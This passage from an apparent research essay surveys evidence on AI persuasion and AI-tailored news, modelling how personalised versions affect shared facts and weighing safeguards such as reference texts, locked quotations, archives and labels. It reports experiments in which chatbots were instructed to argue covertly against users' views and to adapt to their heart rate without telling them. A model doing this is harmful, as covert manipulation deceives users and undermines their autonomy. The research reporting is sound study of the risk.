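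Systems may soon be able to tailor messages using more intimate data than age and politics. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations the chatbot received these signals, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot that used it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole study, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

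These are large effects, but the sample was only 24 people, and the ordinary chatbot lacked both the signals and the instructions to adapt. The instructions are a less likely cause, because in an earlier check with human judges they rarely produced a visible change of style on their own. But the study had no mismatched control, in which the chatbot would have received another person's heart rate. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions (68 percent of its replies contained one, against 92 percent for the ordinary chatbot), so it may have been more persuasive because it was more assertive.

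### How persuasive models are without a profile

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) compared LLMs with human persuaders, not tailored messages with untailored ones. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no difference between LLMs and humans. The pooled effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Only one of the studies, by Salvi and colleagues, used personal data. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

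Later models have been more persuasive than people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with four of them raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat ran to seven turns, so the extra time may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT models to argue using information, the instruction that worked best in the *Levers* experiments, made them less persuasive, so advice about how to persuade with one model may not apply to another.

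Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers.

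The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

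AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants that Hackenburg and Wagner's team examined, which fits the idea that the same kind of argument works on most people. The advantage doesn't depend on detailed profiles, so a government or company that wanted to change opinions would gain far more from a good model and a willing audience than from personality data.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

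Getting people to listen is the hard part, and in all the experiments so far, people had already agreed to take part in a study about some topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to slip its arguments into ordinary use, making it the closest experiment yet to slanted news over time.

The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also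 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the covert chatbot its best chance of persuading people, since few have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. Earlier work by Tappin and colleagues suggests that targeting matters more for some issues than for others. In that work, random and optimized messages both moved opinion on UBI, but only targeted messages clearly moved an opinion about immigration.

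Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert argument would shift 1 percent of votes (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, so possibly none) and the open conversation 21 percent.

Most people hardly ever met the argument. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. That was after the researchers, disappointed by the first five weeks, had put an economics story in everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. To estimate the effect on people who did meet it, they divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who had at least one such conversation, which was 51 percentage points:

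$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the gap. The chatbot also said less about UBI when arguing covertly, about 54 words in a typical conversation compared with 212 in an open one. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

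Even this mild effort made people in the covert group slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but then more users would notice. The participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. But the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally get.

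### What carries over to news

A covert chatbot's main problem is that users rarely raise the subject it is meant to persuade them about. Velez and colleagues found that under 1 percent of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. A news app doesn't have this problem, because its readers choose to open political stories, and each story is a chance to persuade them. A smaller test that the researchers ran in the weeks before their main experiment may be a better guide to the effects of slanted news. They paid all participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favorable view and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The comparison resembles one between a slanted article and a neutral one on the same subject, except that a chatbot can respond to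 objections.

Articles are less persuasive than conversations but still have a sizable effect. In the *Levers* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6 or 7 points, and a conversation moved it about 3 points more. Those messages were written to persuade, however, whereas a news rewriter only has to describe a budget in words its reader will like, using a fixed set of facts. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, a rewriter that is not allowed to add any can't use the most effective means of persuasion.

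For the same reason, which facts a version includes probably matters more than its wording. The liberal and conservative versions in TailorMadeTimes shared nearly all the core facts and differed mainly in wording, and Chopra and colleagues found no effect on polarization. Versions that select different true facts, such as rising rents for one reader and cheaper fuel for another, would change opinions more.

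In most of these experiments, the model usually argued against what people believed, whereas news slanted toward the reader's own side supports those beliefs. People who already agree have less room to move. In the contest between AI and expert humans, AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who were already fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who were already fairly favorable. Reading their own side's version every day may therefore not make people much more partisan on questions they have already decided. The effect could be larger on new issues, where readers have no opinion yet and may form one from the first version they read.

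The hardest thing to judge is time. Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. A person who reads slanted news every week gets a new push before the last one has faded. If each week's reading moves her by $e$ points, and a share $\rho$ of any shift survives to the next week, the total levels off at

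$$e + e\rho + e\rho^2 + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\rho}$$

If 40 percent of a push survives a month, then $\rho$ is about 0.8 and the total is 5 times the weekly push. If 15 percent survives ten months, $\rho$ is about 0.96 and the total is more than 20 times the weekly push. A weekly push of a tenth of a point would therefore add up to between half a point and a little over 2 points, and the total would stay there as long as she kept reading.

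This assumes that each message adds as much persuasion as the last, which is probably too pessimistic. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants during treatment and found no sign that the covert effect grew, but eight weeks of scattered remarks about one policy is a poor substitute for years of news on every subject. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalized and ordinary chatbots among 992 people, but it lasted only five days, and the participants were asking for advice. Persuasion may also fade more slowly in people who get all their news from one app.

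## From many versions to the shared baseline

The eight weeks of covert argument suggest that tailored news may persuade hardly anyone, but it may still weaken the shared baseline. Anna and Ben could have less to talk about with each other even if their politics didn't change.

### A model of two readers

Take a single fact from the inflation report, that rents kept climbing in October. Anna and Ben share it if both of them see the story and both of their versions include it. Let $o$ be the chance that both see the story and $r$ the chance that any one version keeps the fact. Then

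$$P(\text{shared}) = o \times r^2$$

The best available figure for $r$ comes from TailorMadeTimes, where 96.5 percent of core facts were preserved in rewriting. No comparable measurement of $o$ exists, so the table uses illustrative values of 80 percent for neighbours who follow the same front page and 30 percent for those with different feeds.

| Situation | Both see the story | Each version keeps the fact | Both have the fact |
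|---|---|---|---|
| Same stories, one text | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Same stories, tailored versions | 80% | 96.5% | 75% |
| Different feeds, one text per story | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Different feeds, tailored versions | 30% | 96.5% | 28% |
| Same stories, each version uses a random half of the facts | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Rewriting alone reduces the facts Anna and Ben share by about 5 percentage points, while different feeds reduce them by about 50. To have as large an effect as different feeds, rewriting would have to keep only about 61 percent of the facts ($0.8 \times 0.61^2 \approx 0.30$), far fewer than it kept in TailorMadeTimes. The formula treats the two versions' omissions as independent, but this has little effect on the result. It would be 77 percent instead of 75 if both versions always lost the same facts, and 74 percent if they never did.

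The last row shows that rewriting can do harm when software builds each version from a store of facts, because the software then chooses which facts to include. If it picks half the facts at random, it separates the two neighbours more than their different feeds do. No sensible publisher would pick at random, but even versions that keep every core fact can differ on things people discuss, such as the court cases in the DOGE story.

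The model doesn't cover interpretation. Two people who both know that rents rose may blame different causes. The model also leaves out common knowledge, though it can be extended to cover part of this. Suppose Anna knows a fact and wonders whether Ben does. If their stories overlap by 80 percent because each independently sees 89 percent of stories, she can be 86 percent sure that he does. If the overlap is 30 percent, she can be only 53 percent sure, and in either case she would need to know the odds to rely on them.

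### When people get different stories

If selection does most of the damage, experiments that change which news people select should change what they believe happened. In the clearest test, in 2020, political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, the cable channel generally aligned with President Trump, to watch its rival CNN. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a great deal of Fox and almost no CNN. Fortune (2022) gives the sample as 763 people who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) adds that 92 percent called themselves Republicans. A randomly chosen group earned $15 an hour for watching CNN, usually seven hours a week, for four weeks.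 Pop quizzes checked that they were watching, and they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

The two channels covered different events. CNN gave much more time to the pandemic and Fox to race and protests. After a month, the people who had watched CNN were less likely than the control group to believe that the Trump campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies, and less likely to think Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. They also rated Trump 3 points lower on a thermometer scale, but watching CNN had no effect on how they voted. Broockman and Kalla call the mechanism "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a network reports what suits its side and leaves out much of the rest. CNN did this too, saying little about Trump's success in getting Israel and two Gulf states to normalize relations.

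The TailorMadeTimes experiment kept the events the same and changed the wording, and Chopra and colleagues detected no effect on knowledge or polarization. The two experiments fit the model, but the Fox viewers watched about 28 hours of CNN, while the app's users read for about 40 minutes. Switching to CNN also changed the tone of the news as well as its contents. The experiments therefore support the idea that selection matters more than wording, but don't prove it.

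Experiments on social media have made smaller changes to what people see and found smaller effects. The largest came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 American election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) made posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups less prominent for some of their 23,377 volunteers. For three months, such posts made up 36 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 54 percent for the control group. The researchers found no effect on eight measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

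That result is precise, but the treatment changed very little news. News was about 6.7 percent of the median user's feed, and a little under half of it came from like-minded sources. Cutting that like-minded news by a third changes roughly one post in a hundred. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately reduced all like-minded content, because even a friend's holiday photos can signal politics. Most of the replacement posts came from neutral sources, and relatively few came from the other side.

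Another experiment in the project showed participants the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm's ranking. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, the change raised the amount of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 68.8 percent. Polarization and political knowledge didn't change significantly in three months. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook. It didn't significantly change polarization either, but it reduced participants' news knowledge, which is closer to a shared baseline than polarization is.

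All of these experiments took something away from people who had been using the algorithm for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and the researchers paid 4,965 of them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no measurable effect.

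Gauthier and colleagues found that the likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The Meta experiments may therefore have found no effect because the feeds had already influenced people before the experiments began. People's opinions of events in the news changed, but neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected affective polarization, meaning their feelings about the parties. The finding about switching on comes from about 1,200 people, a minority who had avoided the default feed and may be unusual in other ways. Still, anyone who starts getting news from a chatbot today is in the same position as the group that switched the algorithm on.

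Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, found evidence against the popular story of YouTube viewers sliding into extremism. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, each video led to four recommendations. One system recommended mostly videos from the same side as the last one, and the other recommended an even split between the two sides. The slanted system changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but it did not substantially change their attitudes. Each person watched for 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure.

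Hostility may matter more than slant. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign, which moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. Northeastern Global News reports that people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points cooler toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought this reconciled the mixed results, since changing the ideological mix often does little while changing the animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warned against generalizing from the most heated weeks of an election. A news rewriter can add or remove animosity in every story without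 omitting a core fact, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would affect readers as reranking posts did.

### The same facts, different conclusions

Partisans interpreted the same facts differently long before AI could rewrite the news. Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same Facts, Different Interpretations*, surveyed American students repeatedly during the Iraq war. Democrats and Republicans both raised their estimates of American deaths as the toll grew, but they disagreed about whether the number was large. Bisgaard (2019), in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning*, ran four experiments in different countries and found that partisans who got new economic facts corrected their view of how the economy was doing, then assigned credit or blame in whatever way suited their party.

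If Anna and Ben both read that fuel got cheaper after a cut in duty and a fall in the oil price, Anna will probably credit the oil market and Ben the government, even if AI hasn't rewritten the story for either of them.

Tailored frames may add nothing for people with strong loyalties, who already supply their own. But most readers don't care enough about politics to work out which side a fall in fuel prices helps, and with a tailored version they can read the answer in the first sentence. So slanted versions could have their largest effect on people in the middle, who would otherwise have given a mixed answer or none.

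A made-up example shows how much shared understanding could be lost. Suppose two readers who share a fact agree about who deserves credit for it 60 percent of the time if they read the same text, and 40 percent of the time if they read opposed versions. With one text and an 80 percent chance that both see the story, they share the fact and its explanation 48 percent of the time. If tailored versions sometimes omit the fact, so that both readers get it only about 75 percent of the time, the figure falls to 30 percent. About 3 of the 18 percentage points lost come from missing facts and the other 15 from the difference in framing. The true agreement rates could be much closer together, and then the loss would be small.

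### Arguments that many versions erode the baseline

One argument for the erosion of the shared baseline predates capable chatbots and concerns online advertising. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, the philosopher Silvia Milano and her colleagues at Oxford argue that targeting isolates people, because each person sees only the adverts aimed at her and can't compare them with anybody else's. They call this epistemic fragmentation and think neither obvious remedy works. Warning consumers fails because even a sophisticated consumer is vulnerable when she is alone. Monitoring fails because whether an advert does harm depends on who got it and in what circumstances, which platforms and regulators mostly can't see.

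Some of the harm comes from omission. Milano gives the example of shoe adverts crowding out a job advert or a public health announcement that somebody needed. Each shoe advert is harmless, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The inspector would also find nothing wrong with Ben's version of the inflation report, which leaves out rents.

Tailored news also takes away the text that people argue over. When Anna and Ben read the same paper, a quarrel about what the statistics office said can end with somebody fetching the paper. If each has a private version, Anna can still show Ben hers, but he has a good reason to discount it, since the software wrote it for a person who dislikes the government. (He should discount his own for the same reason, and probably won't.)

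Then there are corrections. Suppose that each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting a particular error and reporting it. If $n$ people read the faulty text, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

Suppose one in a thousand readers who see an error complain about it. That rate is a guess, but any plausible rate gives the same pattern. If a story has 10,000 readers and a single text, an error in it is almost certain to draw a complaint. If there are eight versions with equal readerships, as in TailorMadeTimes, and the error is in one of them, 1,250 people see it and the chance of a complaint falls to 71 percent. If every reader has a different version and the model repeats the error in one version out of a hundred, 100 people see it and the chance is under 10 percent. In that last case, the publisher learns about only one copy from a complaint, and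 the other 99 readers stay misinformed unless somebody can work out who they are.

Outsiders would also no longer see what the other side is hearing, which people are already bad at guessing. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, linked surveys to people's web browsing and found that the public is hostile to the other party's news sources, rarely encounters them, and judges them by inaccurate stereotypes. They argue that reading those sources can improve people's opinion of them. Broockman and Kalla's viewers didn't warm to CNN, but they became less likely to agree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Both effects require an outlet that anybody can switch on, and a Republican who wants to know what Democrats are hearing from their chatbots has no such outlet.

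Advertising offers a precedent for getting round this. Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2021) describe how some broadcasters asked audiences to send in the targeted political adverts they saw, so that campaign groups and academics could compare them. This worked because the campaigns ran a limited number of adverts, each of which reached many people. Chatbot answers would be harder to sort, though a language model could do much of the sorting.

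### Audiences were already split

These arguments compare tailored news with a public that reads the same front page, but most countries haven't had such a public for some time. In September 2020, CNN and Fox News covered largely different events. *Deep dive into Meta's algorithms* (Klepper, 2023) reports that liberals and conservatives on Facebook relied on different sources and saw very different amounts of misinformation. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the median American user got 50.4 percent of their Facebook content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side.

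The overlap model can favour tailoring when people already get their news from rival outlets. Suppose Anna and Ben read two such outlets and both see a given story 30 percent of the time. Then both move to one app that covers the same events for everyone but lets each reader choose the slant. Their chance of sharing a core fact rises from 30 to 75 percent, even though Anna's articles now lean left and Ben's lean right. An app like TailorMadeTimes would therefore strengthen the shared baseline if it replaced partisan outlets, but weaken it if it replaced a national broadcaster.

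The split shouldn't be exaggerated either. Only 20.6 percent of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and Nyhan and colleagues cite web traffic data suggesting that few Americans have heavily skewed information diets. People still share some middle ground that could be lost.

Some people also use chatbots to widen their reading. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the 2026 Digital News Report, in which 35 percent of people who use chatbots for news say they use them to combine reports from several outlets, and 33 percent to translate. A reader who compares three papers through a chatbot probably shares more facts with other people than one who reads a single paper.

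### One model for millions of people

A better objection to the claim that AI erodes shared facts is that AI could make accounts of the news more alike. A country has many journalists, but its people may come to rely on three or four chatbots. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) raises the worry that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same LLM. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives reasons to expect even rival models to converge: they train on overlapping text scraped from the web, share the basic objective of predicting the next word, and are fine-tuned with similar methods.

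*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. In its best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor involving time supposedly formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to both the example and the measurement. When they put the same kind of request to 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers used a river and the weaver came fourth, with a long tail of other comparisons such as a pickpocket and a glacier. The original work had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed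 different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of those pairs already passed the threshold for being near-identical. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

So the published case for a hivemind is weaker than its fame suggests, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. For a shared baseline, concentration is what counts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* supplies a human comparison of the sort they found missing. In all 13 languages it tested, models' answers clustered more tightly than people's. Two answers from one model had a similarity of 0.857 and answers from two different models 0.750. (The comparison with one model used only about three human writers.)

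These are studies of metaphors and essays. Work on factual claims is more relevant to news, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did it on a large scale. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million individual claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Then they measured how many different claims a model effectively had to offer. If $p_i$ is the share of a model's claims that fall in group $i$, the effective number is

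$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model can draw on four claims about the inflation figures. If it uses them equally often, $D$ is 4. If it uses one of them 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, $D$ is about 2.6, because the three rare claims add less to $D$.

If Anna and Ben each ask that model for one fact, they get the same one 25 percent of the time when the four claims are equally common and 52 percent of the time with the lopsided distribution ($0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2$). People who study epistemic diversity consider the lopsided model worse because it shows users a narrower range of what is known. Someone worried about the shared baseline would prefer it, so a model can't fully satisfy both concerns.

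Wright and colleagues found that diversity had risen over about three years in most of the model families they tested, which is evidence against the idea that everybody's information is steadily narrowing. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 results of a Google search on the same topic, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found the same narrowness in simpler tests. When asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist, leading models named only about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list, and they named Einstein most often.

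Chatbots may not restore a common front page, for two reasons. In tests by Wright and colleagues, models gave more diverse answers when they had search results to work from, and a chatbot has to search to answer questions about today's news. The tests also didn't tell the models who was asking, whereas real chatbots often have a stored profile of the user that can change their answers. Even if chatbots did give everyone the same account, it could be a poor one. On topics specific to one country, Wright and colleagues found that what models had learned in training matched the English Wikipedia better than the one in the local language. Readers in such a country might share a baseline drawn largely from what English speakers have written about them.

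Giving everyone the same facts also doesn't make those facts common knowledge. If a million people hear the same three facts about the budget from a chatbot, each hears them in a private conversation and doesn't necessarily know that the others heard them too.

### The data that would decide it

The media professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed could say what journalism ought to give the public but often lacked evidence of how personalization would affect it. One thought that readers stop reading as soon as they realize a text is AI-generated, while another expected people to become more tolerant of such texts. Researchers also have little evidence, because experiments so far have mostly measured individuals' attitudes rather than how much the facts they know overlap.

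The most direct evidence would be a monthly survey asking users of different systems about a few major events, with questions on each layer of the baseline. For the inflation report, the questions might be whether prices had risen or fallen over the year, what had become cheaper, why, and what share of the other party's voters know that prices are still rising. Checking the last answer against what those voters say would measure how well people know what others know. The researchers would then compare the answers of two users of the same chatbot, users of two different chatbots, a chatbot user and a viewer of the evening news, and two viewers of rival channels. If tailoring erodes the baseline, chatbot users should agree with each other less than television viewers do, and less each year. If a few models make accounts more uniform, chatbot users should agree more, including across party lines.

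Such a survey would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent in the share who know a fact. Since 10 percent of people use chatbots for news weekly, finding 1,100 of them in the general population would mean contacting about 11,000 people. The 1 percent who call AI their main source are the most likely to show an effect, but finding 1,100 of them would mean contacting 110,000. The Digital News Report surveys about 2,000 people per country, so it would include around 20 of them in each.

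The survey would also need a record of the news people got from chatbots. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a gap came from the rewriting or from the kind of person who uses a chatbot. Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook's own logs to use alongside their surveys. Gauthier and colleagues, working without X's help, paid volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds. Volunteers could share their chatbot conversations about the news in a similar way, although these are more private than a feed and people may withhold the most revealing ones. Randomization would also help. For instance, researchers could offer a free subscription to randomly chosen non-users and compare them with non-users who didn't get the offer.

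The timing of studies matters because switching on the algorithm on X changed people's views, and the change persisted after it was switched off. If personalized news works the same way, a study that starts after most people have adopted it will find no difference between those who keep using it and those who stop, and researchers will wrongly conclude that it never had an effect. For now, nine in ten people don't use a chatbot for news in a given week, so researchers still have a comparison group.

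## Ways to keep tailored versions tied to one record

Publishers can protect the shared baseline before surveys establish how much protection it needs. The cheapest safeguard is a reference version, a fixed published text that readers can open with one tap from any tailored version. It would give Anna and Ben a text that neither could dismiss as written for the other side.

### A fixed text and locked facts

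Few people will tap, since more than half of those who get news from chatbots don't regularly open the article behind the answer. If a tailored version keeps a fact with probability $r$, and a reader opens the reference version with probability $t$, her chance of getting the fact is

$$r' = r + (1-r)\,t$$

Suppose Anna and Ben see the same 80 percent of stories. If their versions are as faithful as those in TailorMadeTimes, the reference version barely matters because few core facts are missing. If each version uses a random half of the facts, the share of facts they both know rises from 20 to 24 percent when one reader in ten opens the reference version, and to 39 percent when four in ten do. These estimates are optimistic because readers who don't know that something is missing have little reason to look for it.

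The reference version may do more good through the few people whose job includes checking coverage than through ordinary readers. A minister's press officer or a rival reporter can compare it with a screenshot of a tailored version. A chatbot answer drawn from several sources has no single original to compare it with.

Locking goes further by having software copy names, figures and quotations from the reference version and reject any draft that lacks a core fact. Instructions alone aren't enough, since Chopra's team and Feroz and Kunst both forbade changes to the facts and still got some. Quotations are the easiest to check, because a simple program can confirm that everything inside quotation marks appears word for word in the reference version. That would catch the invented quotes in the Washington Post's podcast scripts, but not an invented paraphrase of a senator's views.

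Locked quotations are a problem for the readers whom simplification should help, because they stay as difficult as the speaker made them. A translator has to change them in any case. Someone also has to decide which facts are core, and the DOGE court cases show how easily two people could disagree. Even when the core facts are locked, the framing can vary, so one version can credit the government for cheaper fuel and another the oil market. An editor could reduce this variation by locking comparisons in pairs, so that every version giving inflation's distance from its peak also gives its distance from the target.

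A cruder approach is to limit tailoring by topic. TailorMadeTimes ruled out cheerful versions of stories about death, and a newsroom could go further and allow shorter, simpler or translated election stories but no change of tone or frame. It could also wait a few hours before tailoring a new story, since chatbots make many of their mistakes in that period. These limits would frustrate the partisans who most want a slanted version, but they can still get one by pasting the article into a chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested whether topic limits change what readers believe.

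### Defaults and chosen settings

A neutral default protects people who never change the settings and gives them all the same text. It is easy to provide, but readers stay with it only when they see nothing they like better. In the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, the regular version's share of reading time halved once "facts only" replaced the political options. But the two neutral versions together took 64 percent of the time, so a publisher could make the facts-only text the default.

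Letting readers choose their settings avoids the mistakes of inferred profiles, such as treating a nurse who reads about vaccine sceptics as one of them. Reading time is a poor guide to what readers want. In the control group of the same experiment, people who had complained that the news was too opinionated read significantly more when they happened to get a version that addressed their complaint, but those who had found it too complex or too negative did not.

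A chosen setting also has a name, so the app can show Ben which version he is reading. But choosing takes effort that many people won't make, and readers can still choose the version that favors their own side.

### Stored copies and corrections

If a publisher keeps every version, an outsider can compare what different readers got. Storage is cheap. An app that wrote ten separate 300-word stories a day for each of a million readers would produce about 20 gigabytes of text daily. Nobody could read it all, but an auditor doesn't need to. If an error appears in 1 percent of versions, the chance of finding it in a random sample of $n$ is

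$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which reaches 95 percent at about 300 versions. Compare this with waiting for complaints, where an error in one version out of a hundred would probably go unreported.

The main drawback of letting auditors see tailored versions is the risk to readers' privacy. A version written for someone who dislikes the government reveals that view. Auditors therefore need the text and the settings used to produce it, but not the reader's name. Even without a name, the text could identify the reader if it drew on her email.

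Editors need the same archive to make corrections, because they have to find every version that contains an error and reach the people who read those versions. Building stories from stored facts makes it easy to find the versions but not to reach the readers. Reaching readers would normally require a log of who read what, but the app could keep each reader's log on their phone and check it against a public list of corrections. A chatbot company could add a correction to an old conversation, but it would first have to learn that the answer was wrong, when only one person had seen it.

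### What an "AI-generated" label does

Many lawmakers and editors would rather start by labeling AI-written text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text.

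The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Adding an AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96), so the label might have reduced persuasion by a fifth at most. Disbelief doesn't explain this, since 94.6 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were about 3 points less persuasive than messages with the human label.

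The study has limits that matter for news. Calling the model an "expert" may have made it seem more credible, and the researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views. They collected the data in 2024. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the paper has since appeared in PNAS Nexus.

Other experiments had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. It also describes experiments closer to the case of tailored news, in which disclosure made little difference when the messages matched the reader's personality. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested labels on science posts with 433 people, and The Debrief reports that the labels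 made false posts seem more credible and accurate ones less so.

One likely reason for these weak results is that readers of a slanted version need to know which way it leans and what it omits, while the "AI-generated" label describes only how the text was produced. A label such as "Conservative version: tap for the standard one" would be more useful, but like topic limits, it seems not to have been tested in an experiment.

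### Why publishers disagree about disclosure

Publishers have a commercial reason to disclose as little as possible about their use of AI. Editor & Publisher's *Most readers want publishers to label AI-generated articles* reports that Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that most readers want labels but trust outlets less for using them. The penalty isn't limited to news. In 13 experiments summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, whether or not disclosure was required.

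Trusting News, a nonprofit that advises newsrooms, argues for disclosure in *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* and points out that audiences keep asking for it. Disclosure practices vary widely, and *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes formats ranging from a single line to a statement of each step that used AI.

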